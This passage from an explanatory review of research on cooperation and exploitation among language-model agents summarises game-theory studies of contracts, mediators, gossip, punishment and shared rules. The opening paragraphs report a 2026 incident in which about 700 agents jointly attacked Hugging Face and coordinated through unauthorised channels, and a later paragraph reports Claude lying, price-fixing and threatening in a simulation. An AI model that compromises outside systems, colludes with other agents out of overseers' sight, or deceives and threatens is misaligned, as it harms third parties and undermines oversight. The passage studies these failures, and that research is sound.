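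Peers mattered because they shared discoveries and access that few agents would have obtained alone. It is less clear whether they also made one another more willing to misbehave. A researcher could test this in a safe simulation by giving copies of an agent the same information and opportunities while varying how many other agents appeared to be taking part. Suri and Watts similarly used planted players to separate influence from similarity. Running the test on the main model from the incident would be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted researchers' access.

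### What incidents can establish

The July 2026 incident is enough to disprove the claim that agents will work independently just because a developer gives them separate environments and tasks. The agents' written reasoning rules out some explanations for their actions, such as revenge on Hugging Face, though it is not a complete record of the causes.

A single incident is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. The 700 agents influenced each other and shared the same discoveries, so the attack is closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. METR's records also came only from agents that had used the message board, so they cannot show how those agents differed from the thousands that never found it.

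Conditions in the test also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In later preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the risk in those products is much lower than 700 out of 1,200. But OpenAI was assessing its own models, and the experiments don't show how often agents would still cause harm across millions of uses.

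Unauthorised cooperation occurred in more than one test and among more than one developer's agents. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training, it found rare cases of agents setting up improvised channels. The more serious forms of communication became more frequent during one training run. Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. He considers that case less serious.

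METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the origins of the behaviour in training were outside their remit. METR estimates that a full investigation of the cause could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

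Controlled experiments fill some of these gaps. Anthropic ran 120 separate episodes per model, so its results can be used to estimate how often three copies of Mythos 5 reach a truce in that situation. They do not show how often agents at work receive incompatible orders. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it does not say how common that behaviour was. A developer could estimate this by searching its records for agents that changed the same files under different instructions, including those that resolved the conflict without sabotage.

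## Tests of measures against exploitation and retaliation

A countermeasure can reduce a defector's gains, limit the harm retaliation does to others, or both. The strict threshold in a public goods game reduces the defector's gains but does not limit the harm to others, because one mistake ends cooperation for everyone.

### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of measure on the same language models and games. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, so each measure had to make it in an agent's interest to cooperate.

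The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played one another in every combination in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. Without any mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

In the table, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulated selection process in which more successful models became more common. The researchers could not apply this process to reputation.

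| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see their last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change, and each player sees its new partner's last three rounds | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended record | Players also see the records of their partner's past partners, and so on | 0.23 | – |
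| Mediation | Players can let a published program choose their move | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. A contract can remove the incentive to defect by requiring a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

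A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. It might cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect for a player who uses it alone. A player that stays out to defect then gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would get by joining. With either payments or a mediator, the defector loses its gain in the same round, so the other player has no reason to retaliate and neither needs to remember earlier rounds.

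A group's mediator must be either strict or tolerant when a player stays out. In the study's three-player public goods game, each player gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do. If one player stays out, a tolerant mediator still contributes for the two members, who get 1 point each while the outsider gets 2. A strict mediator withholds the members' contributions, and all three players get 1. Strictness doesn't lower the members' payoffs in this game, but it would with a higher multiplier on contributions.

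The agents drafted the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. One good draft was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the winning mediator even when doing so was in their interest. This is the main reason mediation scored below contracts.

A contract may stop defection and still let one agent exploit another through its terms. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, which is more than full cooperation would have given it. Payments only move points between players, so the excess must have come from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

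Selection reduced the share of models that played badly, and no new ones could enter. The scores after selection are therefore less reassuring for an open system, where new defectors can arrive at any time.

The study also included no planted defector, so its ranking shows how well self-interested agents reach cooperation, but not how much a determined defector would earn. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and exploitative agents as still in progress. He adds that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could rank differently.

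### Reputation and gossip

Reputation scored lowest of the four measures, although it is the only one designed for strangers who may never meet again. The models reliably punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

The theory of records suggests one reason. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 point whatever the partner does, which puts the game on the border between offensive and defensive dilemmas. The game also fails the stricter condition that Clark and colleagues derived for simple records. Cooperation based on reputation is possible in such a game but fragile. Some of the models may also have acted like Heller and Mohlin's committed agents, since GPT-4o sometimes chose its moves at random to stay unpredictable.

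Tewolde's simpler explanation is that records are hard to interpret. A contract states what each move will cost, while an agent reading a record has to work out what to predict from it and how to respond. The agents had no way to agree on a standard, and the extended record gave them more to interpret. Both explanations could be true, and a test with a clearly defensive dilemma would help to separate them.

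Gossip can supply some of the missing interpretation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a donation game in which one agent can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to strong criticism. Donors and recipients swap roles after every round, and no two agents meet twice.

Suppose everyone gives only to agents with no bad reports. An agent that gives pays c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth δb today. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

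δ ≥ c/b

If a gift is worth three times what the giver loses, cooperation is stable when agents value the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But universal defection is also stable, because nobody gains by giving if everyone ignores the messages.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and report that gossip consistently raised cooperation. Agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them, while the rest of the group kept cooperating. Gossip can therefore reduce both the defector's gain and misdirected retaliation, as long as the gossip is true.

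A false report makes honest agents withhold help from a cooperator. Zhu and colleagues tested untruthful messages and colluding groups of gossipers, and found that cooperation held up because agents compared the messages with their own experience. This check is limited in a large group, where an agent has no experience of most of the others.

Even rare false reports do lasting damage if nobody forgives. If 1 percent of reports about cooperators are wrong and one bad report means permanent exclusion, half of all cooperators will be excluded after 69 reports each. A group can avoid this by requiring several bad reports before excluding anyone, but a defector can then cheat several times before anyone refuses to deal with it.

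In the donation game, the recipient writes the report, so a known defector that gets no donation can truthfully complain that the donor refused to give. Readers must recognise that the refusal was justified, or donors who punish defectors will be punished themselves. Replacing the written messages with simple marks of good or bad did not work as well, perhaps because a mark cannot explain the circumstances.

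The models also differed in how easy they would be to exploit without gossip. Reasoning models generally cooperated only when a good reputation would benefit them later, while chat models often cooperated even when it was against their interest.

### Punishment

Agents can give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's, instead of retaliating by withholding help. In a public goods game this has a large advantage, because the penalty affects only its target. But punishing is itself a contribution to the group, so members may leave it to others.

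Boyd and Richerson proposed a solution in 1992, in which members punish not only defectors but also those who fail to punish them. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried this with eight language-model agents in a simulated café and pub. The agents split the bill equally, so anyone who ordered the expensive meal made the others pay for part of it. Each agent had instructions to follow one of four strategies:

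| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator-punisher | Always the cheap meal | Defectors |
| Reluctant cooperator | The expensive meal until someone punishes it, then always the cheap one | Nobody |
| Easy-going cooperator | Always the cheap meal | Nobody |
| Moralist | Always the cheap meal | Defectors and members who fail to punish |

The punishment was a scolding, which harmed the target more than the scolder. After each meal, each agent compared its results with those of another agent chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that agent's strategy if the other agent had done better.

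Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that punishment established cooperation with various mixtures of strategies, as the mathematical model predicts. But the strategies made this outcome likely. The only defector was the reluctant cooperator, which always cooperated after one scolding. No agent kept defecting despite punishment, and none punished cooperators.

People sometimes punish cooperators. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, cite experiments that found this antisocial punishment in every human culture studied. They added defectors that punish all cooperators to a standard model. In the model, more successful types leave more offspring, and groups regularly break up and re-form.

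In the paper's equations, cooperation spreads less easily when defectors punish back. In its example, contributing and punishing a whole group each lower a member's payoff by 0.1, and being punished by a whole group lowers it by 0.5. In a large group, cooperators that punish do better than ordinary defectors once they make up more than a third of the group. If the defectors punish back, that threshold rises to 58 percent.

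In this example, a contributor in a group of fewer than nine gets back more than it contributes, so it has no reason to defect even without punishment. Powers and colleagues found that antisocial punishment could prevent cooperation in larger groups under a range of conditions. This contradicts earlier arguments that dividing a population into groups would favour cooperators.

If every agent can punish, the defector can use punishment against the others. The planted agent in the GovSim fishery did this when it threatened to empty the lake if anyone objected. A test of a punishment system for language-model agents should include at least one such agent.

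### Leaving and excluding

An agent that leaves a bad partner protects itself and harms no bystanders. Whether leaving also deters the defector depends on how easily the defector can find someone new. At the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, a defector that finds a new cooperator every round earns a total of 50 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. If it has to spend one round alone after each defection, earning nothing, its total falls to 26. If it earns 1 point in each round alone, its total is 31, which is again more than it would earn by cooperating.

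If only some members avoid the defector, this may change nothing. A defector that can move straight on to the next member after a refusal still earns 5 points a round as long as one member accepts it. Suppose instead that each refusal costs it the whole round, and that a share a of the members refuse after its first defection. Its expected total is then

5 + 45(1 − a)

This is less than 30 only if a exceeds 44 percent. Below that share, avoidance protects the members who practise it, but defection remains profitable.

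Refusing a defector works much better if its first victim can warn everyone. The defector then earns 5 points however large the group is. If members refuse it only after it has cheated them personally, and it meets a new victim every round until none are left, it earns 28.5 points in a group of nine and 30.6 in a group of ten. Refusal based on personal experience therefore deters it only in groups of fewer than ten, as with grim trigger.

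Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let agents leave a partner after any round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each tournament had six copies of one small model. Every agent had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, so leaving a bad partner early saved rounds for a better one. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in three kinds of tournament:

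| Model | Individuals only | Teams of three, playing only the other team | Teams of three, playing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

These results show little about the effect of being able to leave, because agents had that option in all three tournaments. Even with it, two of the models cooperated in less than a quarter of moves when they played as individuals. Tonini and Galke do not compare the agents' scores, so it is unclear whether defectors left to escape retaliation.

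The rise in the last column for two of the models came mostly from cooperation between teammates. Tonini and Galke attribute the rise to the combination of repeated play and rivalry between groups. But they also changed the agents' goal from maximizing their personal score to maximizing both their personal and group scores, which could have caused some of the rise by itself. Rivalry is also a doubtful remedy for hostility, since it may only redirect hostility towards the other team.

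### Influence by example

Another way to limit a defector's influence is to add an agent that encourages the group to cooperate. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained an agent to argue for cooperation and placed it in a team with four untrained agents. All five ran on Qwen3-14B. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent, and reached 95.6 percent when all five agents had the training.

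In the game, two teams each discuss their move and then choose it by majority vote. If both cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the ten rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much as the other seven.

The trained agent worked mainly by persuasion. When the researchers let it announce its vote but not argue, the cooperation rate was only 38 percent. Some of the agent's influence remained after it was removed. In teams that had reached 93 percent cooperation with one trained agent, the rate fell to 64 percent after an untrained agent replaced it. But the remaining agents could still see the outcome of the previous round, which may have kept them cooperating without any lasting change in their views.

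The effect also varied widely with the story used to present the game. In a later set of runs, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent when the game was about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 percent when it was about a trade war.

The same method can spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defection and placed it among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Cooperation fell by 49 percentage points, from 62 to 13 percent. Cooperative agents had raised the rate in Llama teams by only 27 to 34 points, but there was little room for it to rise further. They multiplied the odds of cooperation by between 6 and 19, while the uncooperative agent divided them by about 11. In this game, cooperation seems to spread about as readily as defection when each has an equally well-trained advocate.

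A single advocate for cooperation is most useful where it can address everyone at once. When agents met and traded in pairs, a few cooperative ones had little effect on the rest. Hsing and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 agents had to trade two resources to survive. Without any agents trained to cooperate, neutral agents completed 35 percent of their trades with one another. They completed 30 percent when two fifths of the population had the training and 38 percent when half did. A bad trade made agents less willing to try again, so early failures led to more failures.

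An agent trained to advocate cooperation can reduce hostility but also make its own team easier to exploit. Hsing and colleagues removed training examples that justified retaliation and kept only those that argued for cooperation whatever the other side had done. If both teams cooperated throughout, each would gain 75 points. If one team followed this advice while the other always defected, it would lose 150 points and the defectors would gain 150. The study measures welfare by adding the two teams' points, so the total of 0 would hide this exploitation.

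### Shared rules

A group can also make rules that bind everyone, including a member that ignores arguments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in a version of the GovSim fishery wrote laws as short computer programs. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, share out fish or remove members. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and approved laws took effect automatically. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month to stay in the game.

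Rehm counted a run as a success if the fishery lasted all 12 months and nobody starved, even if the agents had removed a member by law. When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 runs with laws succeeded (75.0 percent), compared with 21 of 40 without laws (52.5 percent). This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). When fish were scarce, the laws made no significant difference to survival.

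In principle, a catch limit is close to ideal against a greedy member, because it removes the gain directly and nobody else has to overfish in retaliation. But the study planted no defector, so it did not test this directly. When fish were plentiful, the rate of overfishing was about the same with laws (19.8 percent) as without them (20.8 percent), so the laws may have helped in some other way, for example through the sharing of fish with members who were running short.

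The agents approved 35 percent of proposed limits on one another's catches, but only 1.6 percent of proposals to immediately remove a named member. Agents in this fishery proposed removals because there was too little food, and they might vote differently if the member had cheated.

The wording of the ballot also affected the vote. Rehm had agents vote on several versions of the same removal law. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed, and 55 percent when the removal would take place only in a later crisis. Even agents that saw the full program voted this way. A defector could exploit this by proposing a rule that looks harmless but would later remove a rival.

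Agents can exploit missing rules as well as bad ones. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported tests in which agents arranged a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. In group conversations with three assistants, the agents succeeded in 90 percent of runs when all were honest. When one faulty agent answered promptly but kept making excuses, they never succeeded if all ran on GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 30 percent of runs if the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

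The honest agents did not know how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. Some booked a time and then cancelled it when the faulty agent objected. A rule that the meeting could go ahead with most of the assistants would have stopped the faulty agent from blocking it, without punishing anyone. The tolerant threshold in a public goods game also lets the group continue despite one bad member, but under the meeting rule that member would gain nothing from being tolerated.

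False information was a harder problem. When a faulty agent claimed that someone's other appointment had been cancelled, the victim acted on the claim in every run with GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30 percent of runs when one agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison may overstate Claude's advantage, because the researchers had refined their attacks on GPT-5.4.

Chugh and colleagues propose a set of shared protections they call a social harness. It would verify agents' identities, keep messages in order, check incoming messages, set rules for each task, and keep records so that an institution could investigate misconduct. Verified identities would make exclusion more effective, because an expelled agent could not return under another name. The researchers have not yet tested whether the harness works.

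### Training agents to resist exploitation

All of these measures change an agent's surroundings. Developers can also train the agent itself to resist exploitation, but an agent that retaliates more readily will start more conflicts by mistake.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how quickly this cost grows. Suppose both players retaliate against a defection with the same probability, and later rounds count fully. At the standard payoffs, the results are:

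| Chance of retaliating | Gain from one deliberate defection | Further defections after one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 67% | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | −0.4 | 4 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 9 |
| 100% | −1 | No limit |

Retaliating against more than 67 percent of defections is enough to deter a deliberate defector. Raising the rate from 80 to 90 percent reduces that defector's score by only another 0.3 points, but more than doubles the number of defections that follow an accidental defection. Generous tit for tat does well because its retaliation rate stays near the lowest that still deters defectors.

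Training can also make an agent too suspicious. Imagine an agent that recognises 90 percent of hostile partners and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the others. If half of its partners in training are hostile, only one in ten of those it suspects is innocent. If 1 percent of its partners are hostile after release, more than nine in ten of those it suspects are innocent. The agent would be no worse at judging partners, but most of its retaliation would now fall on innocent agents.

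Anthropic has linked lying, price-fixing and threats by Claude in a business simulation partly to training meant to make the model resist adversarial agents. Price-fixing goes beyond retaliation because it harms customers who have done nothing to the agent. A model trained against opponents who deceive and threaten may learn to treat business as a contest in which everyone does so. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without this training would show how much it contributed.

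A developer can reduce the conflict between preventing exploitation and limiting retaliation by training agents to respond more precisely. An agent that checks a suspicious claim, refuses a bad contract or stops dealing with one partner becomes harder to exploit without harming anyone else. A test of this would need partners that defect deliberately, partners that cooperate but sometimes make mistakes, and bystanders that the agent could harm. If the test included only deliberate defectors, an agent could get a perfect score by retaliating every time.
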